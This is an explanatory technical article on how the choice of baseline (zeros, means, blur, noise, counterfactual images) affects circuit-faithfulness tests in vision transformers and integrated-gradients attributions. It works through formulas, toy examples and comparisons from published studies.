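# Choosing counterfactual baselines for images when testing circuit faithfulness

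## What a baseline is and where it enters a circuit test

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A circuit, one of their main objects of study, is a subset of the network's components, or of the connections between them, that they think is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising zebras in photographs. To test a proposed circuit, they switch off everything outside it and check whether the network still shows the behaviour.

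Every component in a network outputs numbers on every run, and later components need some numbers as input, so a circuit test can't simply switch a component off. Whoever runs the test has to choose a baseline, which is the set of values that stand for "this information is absent". The baseline might be zeros, an average over many images, random noise, or the component's output on a different image.

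### The vision transformer as a graph

Most of the vision models in this work are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the first widely used ones by feeding pieces of an image to an architecture designed for text. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square image patches, each P by P pixels. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches yields 196. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the ViT-Base version), and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position to produce a token. One further token, the class token, starts out the same for every image, and the classifier takes only this token's final state.

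The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads and an MLP block. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. As Murphy (2026) stresses in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, only attention moves information from one image patch to another.

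Neither part overwrites a token's vector. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. Their subject was small language models, but the arithmetic carries over to images:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

At any depth, the stream is the original token plus the sum of everything earlier components have added. Elhage and colleagues also showed that the heads within a layer act independently, and each adds its own term to the sum.

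A component's input is a sum with one term per earlier component, so researchers can replace one term and leave the others alone. This lets them draw the model as a graph. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) does this for vision transformers, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that takes in its output. ViT-Base has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP blocks, and the number of edges grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. To limit the computation needed for the search, the paper gives all the heads in a layer one entry point, which divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads per layer.

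A circuit in their sense is a subset of the edges. Others define it by nodes. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) defines each component as an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one token position. Under either definition, everything outside the circuit is its complement, and the test applies the baseline there.

### One faithfulness test, step by step

Replacing an activation (the output of a component on a given run) with a baseline value is called ablation. Activation patching means copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another; the name has nothing to do with image patches. Usage is loose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for language models, note that "activation patching" can also cover zeros and noise, and that "resample ablation" is the narrower term for values taken from another input. Miller,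 Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the operation for a whole circuit C in a model M as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside C

where x is the input, ã is the baseline value, and "do" is the notation of causal inference for forcing a variable to a value. They list six choices that an experimenter makes in such a test, from how finely to divide the model to which token positions to ablate. The baseline value is one of the six.

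A test of a proposed circuit for "zebra" needs a clean image, which shows a zebra, and usually a corrupted image, with the zebra removed or changed.

1. Run the full model on the clean image and record a measure of the behaviour, m. A common one is the logit difference: the model's raw score for "zebra" minus its raw score for some other class.
2. Obtain the baseline. For resample ablation, run the corrupted image and store its activations. For mean ablation, average each activation over a dataset. For zero ablation there is nothing to compute.
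3. Run the clean image again, this time overwriting everything in the complement with baseline values. Components inside the circuit still compute their outputs, but from an input that is now part clean and part baseline.
4. Record m once more and compare.

The circuit is faithful if m stays close to its value in the full model. Żukowska and colleagues allow task performance to fall by no more than a small amount when only the circuit's edges carry clean activations. They measure performance by classification accuracy and take their baseline from photographs with the object painted out. On a ViT-Base classifier, they reached near-perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the edges. However, accuracy is a lenient measure, because the "zebra" score can drop a lot before another class overtakes it.

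A more common way to report the result puts it on a scale. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

F = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Here "all ablated" is the model with every component at its baseline value, sometimes called the empty circuit. A score of 0 means the circuit matches the empty circuit on m, and 1 means it matches the full model. Scores can fall outside this range. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that some attention heads in language models push the output away from the correct answer, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model.

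In this formula, the baseline affects m(circuit), because the complement holds baseline values while the circuit runs, and it sets m(all ablated), which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. As a hypothetical example, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 8 and the circuit alone has 5. If the baseline is activations from a picture of a horse, the all-ablated model might favour "horse" and have a logit difference of −4, so F = (5 + 4)/(8 + 4) = 0.75. If the baseline is dataset averages, the all-ablated model might favour neither class and have a logit difference of 0, so F = 5/8, or about 0.63. This example holds m(circuit) fixed, but in practice it would change too, and only experiments can show how far real scores shift.

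With resample ablation, the all-ablated term is the model's output on the corrupted image, provided the overwriting includes the image tokens at the input. The denominator is then the gap between the model's outputs on the two images. When the model barely distinguishes the images, that gap is close to zero and the ratio becomes meaningless. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) normalise their patching results in a similar way and keep only the pairs in which the model classifies both members correctly.

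Other scores use the baseline in slightly different ways. Miller and colleagues describe an older percentage that divides the ablated model's logit difference by the full model's and subtracts nothing, so the baseline affects only the numerator. *MechRL* (2026), which studies the language model GPT-2, compares whole output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It scales the result by the divergence with every edge cut, so the baseline affects both the numerator and the denominator.

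### Changing the pixels or changing the activations

An experimenter can apply a baseline to the image or inside the model. A pixel baseline is an altered image, such as a zebra photo with a grey square over the zebra, a blurred copy of the photo, or an all-black image. The model then computes its activations from the altered image as usual. Integrated gradients is one method that depends on the choice of pixel baseline. It scores each pixel by adding up gradients along a path from the baseline image to the real one.

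An activation baseline sets an internal value directly, without using a replacement picture. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used such baselines in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They wrote the output of its vision transformer as a sum of direct contributions from layers, heads and image patches, then replaced the contributions of all the MLP blocks at once with their averages over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy in the largest model fell only from 77.95% to 76.30%. No picture corresponds to that intervention. It also leaves intact whatever the MLP blocks pass on to later layers, so the small drop reflects only their direct effect on the output.

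In resample ablation, the experimenter edits or swaps the picture, runs the model on it, and inserts the resulting activations into a run on the clean image. Mueller and colleagues give the usual argument for this, which is that components only take values they would produce on some input, whereas noise and constants don't guarantee this. The argument applies to each activation separately. If a run takes half its activations from a zebra photograph and half from an empty field, the combination may be one that no single image would produce. It may therefore be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything encountered in training, even though each half is ordinary.

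A finding that blurred images make good pixel baselines for attribution maps may not apply to average activations in a circuit test, because the two interventions give the later layers different inputs.

### Restoring and destroying

In patching, an experimenter can either insert clean activations into a run on the corrupted image, to find which ones restore the behaviour, or insert corrupted activations into a run on the clean image, to find which ones destroy it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and warn that they are not symmetric.

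Their toy example has three components. C switches on if A or B is on, and only C feeds the output. A and B are both on for the clean image and both off for the corrupted one. Restoring A or B alone switches C on, so a sweep that restores one component at a time finds all three. Destroying A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other keeps C on, so a sweep that destroys one component at a time finds only C. If C instead needs both A and B, destroying one at a time finds all three and restoring one at a time finds only C.

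Real models contain redundancy of the "or" kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models that take over when an experimenter ablates the usual head, in one case compensating for about 70% of the lost effect. In vision transformers, Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class from different samples of images and found that their edges overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). They attribute the mismatch to several partly overlapping routes that can each support the behaviour.

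An experimenter testing a whole circuit also has to decide whether to overwrite the circuit or its complement. Miller and colleagues set out the four combinations:

| Starting image | Activations inserted | Where | Outcome if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Clean | Circuit | Behaviour returns |
| Clean | Corrupted | Complement | Behaviour stays |
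| Corrupted | Clean | Complement | Behaviour stays absent |

The third row is the faithfulness test described above. The second row's test is more lenient because clean activations inserted into the circuit can also pass along edges outside it. Overwriting all of those edges prevents this.

Even the stricter test cannot settle the "or" case, because a circuit made of A and C scores 1 with B at its baseline value, and a circuit made of B and C also scores 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) adds a second measure, completeness, which ablates the circuit instead and checks that performance falls to the all-ablated level. Completeness detects a rival route that bypasses the circuit altogether, but it would not detect the missing B, because B reaches the output only through C, which is ablated with the rest of the circuit. A high score therefore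 shows that the circuit is enough when everything else is held at baseline values, not that the model uses nothing else.

### Why images are harder than text

In text, the corrupted input is often one word away from the clean one. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual technique, symmetric token replacement, which swaps a word for a related one with the same number of tokens. This can give very tight control. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked vision-language models, which pass tokens from an image encoder to a language model, whether a question about a picture was safe. One of their text pairs differs only in whether somebody asks to stand "behind" or "beyond" a railing. For patching single tokens, they kept only pairs that differ at exactly one position. Each token in the language model takes information only from earlier ones, so every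 activation before the changed word is identical in the two runs.

Their image pairs were much less cleanly matched. Each of the 60 pairs has a mask marking the region the edit was meant to change, but only 14 are pixel-identical outside the mask. In the other 46, the generative editing tool also altered pixels elsewhere. Even the 14 clean pairs don't give a clean separation inside the model, because the image encoder can spread the difference to tokens outside the mask. Attention in a vision transformer typically runs between all patches, so there are no "earlier" tokens that an edit leaves untouched.

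An object also occupies many tokens from the start, so overwriting one or two of a zebra's patches would leave much of the evidence for a zebra intact. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), which studies conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model would expect, applies its steering intervention at every token position because the visual information is spread across hundreds of image tokens. Nikankin and colleagues ran the full faithfulness test on three vision-language models, using randomly chosen counterfactual prompts as the baseline. They needed 15% of components on average for visual tasks, against 7% for the same tasks in text, and attribute the difference to the larger number of image tokens. Murphy's experiments suggest that single patches also hold a lot of evidence. A small vision transformer trained without any attention, so that patches could not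 exchange information, still reached 69.2% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against 78.2% for the ordinary version.

The tester must also choose what to put in the object's place. A zebra has no obvious substitute in the way that "Mary" can be replaced with "Alice". If a horse replaces the zebra, the test isolates whatever separates zebras from horses, perhaps the stripes, and misses anything that responds to four-legged animals in general. If empty grassland replaces it, the test also detects the parts that respond to animals. Mueller and colleagues point out, for language models, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and this applies more strongly where no convention fixes the substitute. Żukowska and colleagues cut the object out and use a generative model to fill the hole with plausible background. Golovanevsky and colleagues use pairs of real photographs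 whose labels differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Two such photographs can also differ in background, lighting and pose, so the baseline changes those along with the animal.

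## Black, grey, blurred, noisy and averaged images in integrated gradients

The debate over baselines began with pixels. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published integrated gradients in 2017, and researchers have since proposed at least eight kinds of baseline image for it. Nearly all the evidence concerns pixels rather than activations, and most of it comes from convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across the image, rather than from vision transformers.

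### The formula and completeness

A simpler method takes the gradient of the model's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. This fails once the score has levelled off. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) repeats an example from the 2017 paper, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same flattening in Inception V4, a convolutional classifier. As a photograph faded in from its baseline, the score for the correct class rose early and then barely moved.

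Integrated gradients therefore adds up gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline image x' to the real image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

Here f is the model's score for a class and i indexes one pixel (strictly, one colour channel of one pixel). As α goes from 0 to 1, x' + α(x − x') blends from x' to x. The integral is the average gradient for pixel i over those blends, and the formula multiplies it by the total change in the pixel's value. In the one-dimensional example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

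This equals f(2) − f(0), and the match isn't a coincidence. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions always sum to the difference between the two outputs:

Σ IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x')

This property, called completeness, lets users check the approximation. Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of blends, and if the attributions don't add up to f(x) − f(x'), the user needs more blends. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method that explains vision models through concepts, uses between 50 and 300.

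Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one. It does mean that the attributions explain the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline, not the image's output alone. The baseline's score is rarely zero. Cui and Fan point out that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores when given an all-black image.

### Two pixels, three answers

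An invented model with two pixels shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline x'. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the score is f(x) = −2x₁ + x₂. The image to explain is x = (0, 1), where the first pixel is black and the second is white, so f(x) = 1. The gradient is (−2, 1) everywhere, so each pixel's attribution is its value minus its baseline value, multiplied by its gradient.

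| Baseline | f(x') | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum, f(x) − f(x') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Pixel 2 receives all the attribution with a black baseline, and pixel 1 receives all of it with a white one. Completeness holds in every row, and every row is correct. Using a black baseline explains why this image scores higher than a black image. Pixel 1 is black in both, so it can't contribute to the difference. Using a white baseline explains why the image scores higher than a white image, and pixel 2 contributes nothing to that difference. Which pixel matters more therefore depends on the baseline, so the question is incomplete without one.

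The grey baseline's attributions match the 2 to 1 ratio of the model's weights only because 0.5 is equally far from both pixels, so the match doesn't show that grey is a fair choice. A darker grey of 0.3 gives (0.6, 0.7), which reverses the order.

### Pixels that match the baseline

The zeros in the table come from the factor (x_i − x'_i). A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets no credit, however much the model depends on it. Sturmfels and colleagues show this on ImageNet photographs, where a black baseline leaves the black parts of a killer whale out of the map. With a baseline of another constant colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead. They add that the inventors of the method knew about this and accepted it, since a baseline is meant to represent absence and an absent feature should get no credit. Giving black pixels no credit is a problem when they are themselves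 evidence.

Skin cancer images are an example of this. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish melanoma from two kinds of benign lesion. Black is a strong sign of melanoma in their images, but a lesion's dark pixels would be very close to a black baseline, so the formula would give them almost no credit for a diagnosis that depends on them. For that reason, the researchers used noise instead of black. Completeness adds a second problem because, if black pixels raise the melanoma score, an all-black image may itself score high, leaving little difference to distribute among the pixels. Margeloiu and colleagues note that black is a common baseline for retinal photographs, so whether it can represent absence depends on what black means in that type of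 image.

Black is still the default baseline. OPTIMUS-Prime uses it, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard practice. Cui and Fan defend it by arguing that people describe a picture relative to a blank black one, and that both people and models work from pixel values, whose natural origin is zero.

The second half of that argument is weak, because the colour at the origin depends on how images are stored. Suppose we stored the two-pixel model's images as negatives, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and changed its weights to match. Every image would get the same score, but an all-zero baseline would now be white, and the attributions would change from (0, 1) to (2, 0). Many models also rescale pixels before using them, so an all-zero input may not be black. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated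 Gradients*, rescaled handwritten digits to run from −0.42 to 2.82, which makes zero a dark grey, and tested "zero" and "black" as separate baselines.

### Blurred images, and a path made of blur

A blurred baseline replaces each pixel of the photograph with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who had argued that blurring is a natural way to delete part of a picture. Using this baseline assumes that the model gets its information from fine detail and none from what remains after heavy blurring.

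Blurring hardly changes pixels in flat regions. Sturmfels and colleagues warn that a blurred baseline therefore favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, such as those on edges and in fine textures. The middle of the killer whale's black flank would stay black after blurring and would still get almost no credit. The experimenter also has to choose how much to blur, because a lightly blurred whale is still recognisable. Sturmfels and colleagues used a standard deviation of 20 in their tests and called such settings somewhat arbitrary.

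In ordinary integrated gradients with a blurred baseline, the path is still a straight line, so the images along it are the sharp photograph faded into the blurred one. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, changed the path as well. Their method, blur integrated gradients, starts from a very blurred image and sharpens it step by step. If L(α) is the image blurred at scale α, the attribution is

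BlurIG_i = ∫ (∂f(L)/∂L_i) × (∂L_i/∂α) dα, with α running from ∞ down to 0

They argue for this path because removing information from an image should never add new information. If a step along the path creates a shape that isn't in the photograph, the score may change because the model has detected that shape. They borrow a condition from scale-space theory, the mathematics of viewing an image at several levels of detail. As the blur increases, no bright spot may get brighter and no dark spot may get darker. Among smoothing filters that treat all directions and scales alike, only the Gaussian blur meets this condition. Fading to black meets only a weaker version, because it creates no new spots but can make dark ones darker, and fading to noise fails both versions.

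The path also shows the level of detail at which the score rises. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution built up as the blur's standard deviation fell from 6 to 3. For a Maltese dog, it built up between 3 and 0, which makes sense if the network tells dog breeds apart by fine texture. In a photograph the network correctly classified as "eggnog", blur integrated gradients highlighted the packaging label, while two other methods highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues tested similar containers without a label, and the network classified them as "water jug". This test is better evidence than how the map looks, though it covers only one kind of object.

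Xu and colleagues' method uses the most blurred image on the path as its baseline, although they present the method as needing no baseline. The user has to choose a maximum blur strong enough to leave nothing informative in that image. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the image's score.

The preference for edges also remains. Xu and colleagues show that a pixel's rate of change along the path is proportional to its Laplacian, which measures how much the pixel differs from its immediate surroundings. Flat areas add nothing until the blur is wide enough to bring in colour from outside them. Kim and colleagues, who propose a competing path, found that the resulting maps mostly trace the object's silhouette.

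### Noise, and the farthest possible image

For a uniform noise baseline, the experimenter draws every pixel at random from the valid range. The result looks like television static and is not biased toward edges. For a Gaussian noise baseline, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation to each pixel of the real image.

Both treat pixels as independent of each other, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Sturmfels and colleagues suspect that this is why maps made with Gaussian noise look smooth: without the correlation between neighbours, the model can no longer use one pixel to represent a whole group, so the credit spreads across the group. They also show that averaging over Gaussian baselines is almost the same calculation as SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

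A single draw of noise has scattered blind spots where random pixels land close to the real values. Averaging the attributions over many draws removes most of these blind spots. In the two-pixel model, averaging over uniform noise gives (1, 0.5), the same as mid-grey. For a linear model, the average of the attributions equals the attribution from the average baseline, so averaged noise and grey can give different results only to the extent that the model is non-linear.

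Gaussian noise brightens a pixel as often as it darkens it, so in a linear model the positive and negative attributions average to zero. This result may not hold for real networks, which are far from linear. Sturmfels and colleagues also cut the noise off at the ends of the pixel range, which prevents exact cancellation for fully black or fully white pixels. Still, noise with a small standard deviation is an odd way to represent absence, because the baseline is the original photograph with some grain on it.

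Noise can also create features. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a random baseline produced attributions outside the starfish that the network had recognised. They trace these attributions to bright and dark spots that the noise adds along the path. Averaging over several runs reduces the problem but takes more computation, and they regard it as a heuristic fix.

Margeloiu and colleagues used both kinds of noise as baselines for their skin images. With either kind, the attributions fell mainly inside the lesion if the network was trained adversarially, on images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors. An ordinary network gave noisier maps, so replacing the black baseline dealt with its known blind spot but wasn't enough by itself to produce clean maps.

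The maximum-distance baseline removes the blind spot by moving each pixel to whichever end of the range is farther away, so dark pixels become white and light ones become black. Every pixel is then at least half the range from its baseline. In the two-pixel model, this baseline is (1, 0) and the attributions are (2, 1).

The result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph that keeps the object's outline. Sturmfels and colleagues, who constructed it, concede that it contains too much information about the original to represent missing information. It is also unstable around mid-grey, where a tiny change in a pixel flips its baseline between black and white. It scored lowest of all the baselines on both networks in Tan's later tests on handwritten digits.

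### Averaging over photographs from the dataset

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with the training data. Their method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many real images:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i]

The average E is over images x' drawn from the dataset D and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The computer estimates it by repeatedly picking a random image and a random point on the line between that image and x, and taking one gradient there. The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average score over the dataset.

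Expected gradients was designed to be fast enough to use during training, so that a network could be penalised for undesirable attributions. Integrated gradients needs tens or hundreds of gradients per image, but expected gradients can use a single random sample at each training step because the errors average out over many steps. It is less efficient for explaining one image after training. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, for the same number of samples, it converges more slowly than integrated gradients with one baseline.

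No single colour is now invisible, because the dataset photographs contain many colours at every position. The method assumes that a missing pixel takes the values it usually has in the dataset, so the explanation depends on the choice of dataset. If half the images in a dataset show melanoma, the average melanoma score is already high, and the attributions explain only what raises an image's score above that average. The path also passes through odd images, such as an even blend of a whale and a goldfinch.

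Using the average image as the only baseline is a different procedure, although the two give the same result for linear models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the mean as in or near the range of real data but potentially very atypical. For example, the average of thousands of photographs is a brownish haze that doesn't resemble any of them.

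Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients scored better than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures. The data were synthetic and not images, and the margins were small (3.731 against 3.667 on the first measure). Their significance test gives p = 0.000072, which is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 independent tosses of a fair coin. The 18 measures are unlikely to be independent, because they all score the same attributions on the same test samples, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

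### The 2020 comparison and why it had no winner

Sturmfels and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of these baselines on images. They took 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly and computed attributions with each baseline, using 500 samples per image. Then they removed increasing percentages of the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how far the score for the true class fell. The score should drop quickly if the attributions rank the most important pixels highest. They filled the removed pixels with mean values in one version of the test and blurred values in another, and included a random ranking as a control.

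Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

Removing scattered pixels may not remove much information, since their values can be inferred from the neighbouring pixels that remain. So the researchers ran a second test, in which they removed a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines performed about the same in this test, and only slightly better than random. The researchers suggest this is because ImageNet objects tend to be in the middle of the picture, where even a random map has its centre of mass.

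They declined to name a winner, and their reasons still apply to most later comparisons:

- The test needs a baseline of its own. Something has to fill the removed pixels, and the success of blur under a blur test suggests that each baseline does best when the filler resembles it. They wondered whether uniform noise would gain in the same way from a noise test, but didn't run one.
- Equal sample counts aren't equal treatment. A constant image needs fewer samples to converge than a distribution does.
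- They tried only one strength of blur and one of Gaussian noise.
- A photograph with missing pixels is out-of-distribution, so the score may fall because the input is strange and not because the pixels mattered. The blended images inside integrated gradients have the same defect.

Judging the maps by eye is no better. The researchers altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top-left corner encoded the correct answer, then trained a network on them that scored above 99%. A plain edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced an attractive outline of each digit, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, so the expected gradients map was accurate even though it looked worse.

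This weakens much of the visual evidence for any baseline, including the maps that favour blur. The corner test worked because the researchers had set the correct answer in advance. Nobody knows the correct answer for a network trained on ordinary photographs, and the dispute over which tests best approximate it concerns attribution methods in general.

### Letting the model define "no information"

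Tan's objection to all these choices is that they look uninformative to people, which doesn't mean they are uninformative to the model. A classifier trained to separate black images from white ones would treat a black baseline as overwhelming evidence. Tan's maximum-entropy baseline is the input that leaves the model as undecided as possible:

x' = argmax H(softmax(f(x)))

Softmax turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, and the entropy H is highest when all classes are equally likely. Tan finds the image by gradient ascent, adjusting its pixels until the entropy stops rising. The same image then serves as the baseline for every input to that model.

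More than one image can fit the definition. If f in the two-pixel model is the score that decides between two classes, the model is undecided at every image on the line f = 0. Black (0, 0) and the image (0.5, 1) are both on that line, but black gives attributions of (0, 1) and the other gives (1, 0). So two equally neutral baselines can still produce the original disagreement. A model can also be undecided because the evidence conflicts. A picture with half a zebra and half a horse might split the probabilities evenly, even though it isn't empty.

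Tan's supporting evidence is mixed. On small artificial tables of data with known correct attributions, the best baseline was close to the point of maximum entropy. Tan then scored baselines on images with a removal test that uses the maximum-entropy image as its filler, which should favour the maximum-entropy baseline. That baseline came first on a simple network for handwritten digits, with 0.321 against 0.274 for the best rivals. On a larger network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, Gaussian noise scored 0.451, uniform noise 0.447 and maximum entropy 0.445. A random map scored 0.322 on the same network and a black baseline only 0.381, so the test didn't separate good maps from meaningless ones by much.

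Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a neutral input must lie on the model's decision boundary, where the output favours no class. Many images can meet this condition, so their algorithm searches for points on the boundary and uses a selection rule to choose one for each input. They want the sign of an attribution to be meaningful. In a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, for example, a positive value for the size of the hippocampus should mean that a larger hippocampus moves the prediction towards the healthy class. They tested the algorithm only on synthetic data, so their results don't show whether it works on photographs.

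*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies a baseline output, with equal probability for every class, instead of a baseline image. The method changes the real photograph in small steps so that the model's prediction moves towards that output, and adds up gradients along the way to get the attributions. Completeness holds relative to the final image, whose prediction may fall short of the even split. The final image depends on limits on the step size and on a preference for smooth changes. Without the smoothing, the method changed the photographs in speckles and scored worse on most measures. Researchers using this method still have to choose the output and several settings, though these choices are easier to state openly than the choice of an image.

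In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) had earlier applied integrated gradients to the activations of a hidden layer. Their baselines included the activations for black and white images and a maximum-entropy point. They also tried baselines that remove one concept and leave the rest of the picture in place. To remove stripes, for example, the baseline is a − λv, where a is the real activation, v is the direction in activation space that separates striped images from others, and λ sets how much of the stripes to remove. They expected the best baseline to depend on the application. Integrated gradients on the connections of a circuit also needs a baseline made of activations.

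### Comparisons since 2025

Kim and colleagues ran the cleanest recent test, because they varied the baseline and the path separately, using 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18, a convolutional network. One path, guided integrated gradients, changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Their own spectral path splits the difference between baseline and photograph into components and adds the largest first, so broad structure appears before fine detail. Higher scores mean the attributions rank pixels better, as tested by adding or removing pixels in ranked order.

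| Path | Black | Mean colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a straight-line path, switching from a black baseline to a blurred one nearly doubles the score. But each baseline ranks first on one path, and black ranges from worst to best depending on the path. On this evidence, blur is better than black for straight-line paths, but not in general. The table covers one network and one measure, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

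In the main experiment, blur integrated gradients scored 0.312, while a straight-line path from a blurred image scored 0.304 on the same network and dataset. Most of the method's gain over a black baseline therefore seems to come from the blurred baseline, and little from the blur path that Xu and colleagues justified.

Martino and Tschiatschek found a similar result to the 2020 one. Across six convolutional networks, blur integrated gradients ranked pixels best among the existing methods. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.563 when they added pixels in order of importance, against 0.415 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.492 for FRInGe. Their test also blurs the missing pixels, which they suggest may explain the lead. On a measure that also accounts for the size of each attribution, FRInGe led on five of the six networks, although that test used blur too.

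Another approach is to use several baselines and weight some more than others. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, used six: black, white, the photograph's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise. For each baseline, they computed an attribution map and counted how many of the top-ranked pixels they had to mask to halve the model's score. They gave more weight to baselines that required fewer masked pixels. They calculated the weights separately for each photograph, so black can count far more in one than in another.

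This improved the results on all seven networks they tried, compared with weighting all six images equally. The score that remained as they deleted pixels, where lower is better, fell by 19% to 36%. This result is partly circular, since they chose the weights with one deletion test and measured success with another. Overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the object, which is independent of the weighting, also improved by 6% to 19%. But that measure assumes the network looks at the object, and the planted corner in the digits shows that this can be false. The method took about 5.7 times as long per image. Tran and colleagues call the equal-weight version expected gradients, but it averages over the same six artificial images, so their results don't show that weighting beats averaging over real photographs.

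ViT-B/16, the only vision transformer among the seven networks, had the smallest relative gain on both measures. Its deletion score fell from 0.132 to 0.106, and its overlap rose from 0.387 to 0.409.

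## Covering image patches compared with removing them

Integrated gradients replaces the whole image with a baseline, but many other tests replace only part of it. An experimenter covers the zebra in a photo, or a few patches of it, and uses the change in the model's output to measure how much the covered part mattered. That measure is wrong if the model also responds to the cover. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this distortion missingness bias. They proposed avoiding it in vision transformers by deleting the patches' tokens instead of covering the patches. Their evidence, like nearly all the evidence on this question, comes from changing a model's input, not its internal activations.

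### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches step by step from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, either in random order or starting with the most or least salient. They painted the patches black for the ResNet and dropped the matching tokens for ViT-S.

As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph dotted with black squares slightly resembles. The ResNet's prediction also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the old ones. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread across the classes and changed much less often.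 When they did change, it was usually to a related class, such as from flatworm to sea slug.

Replacing black with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel barely changed the ResNet's results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a fully blurred photograph was still roughly recognisable, so blurring also removed less information.

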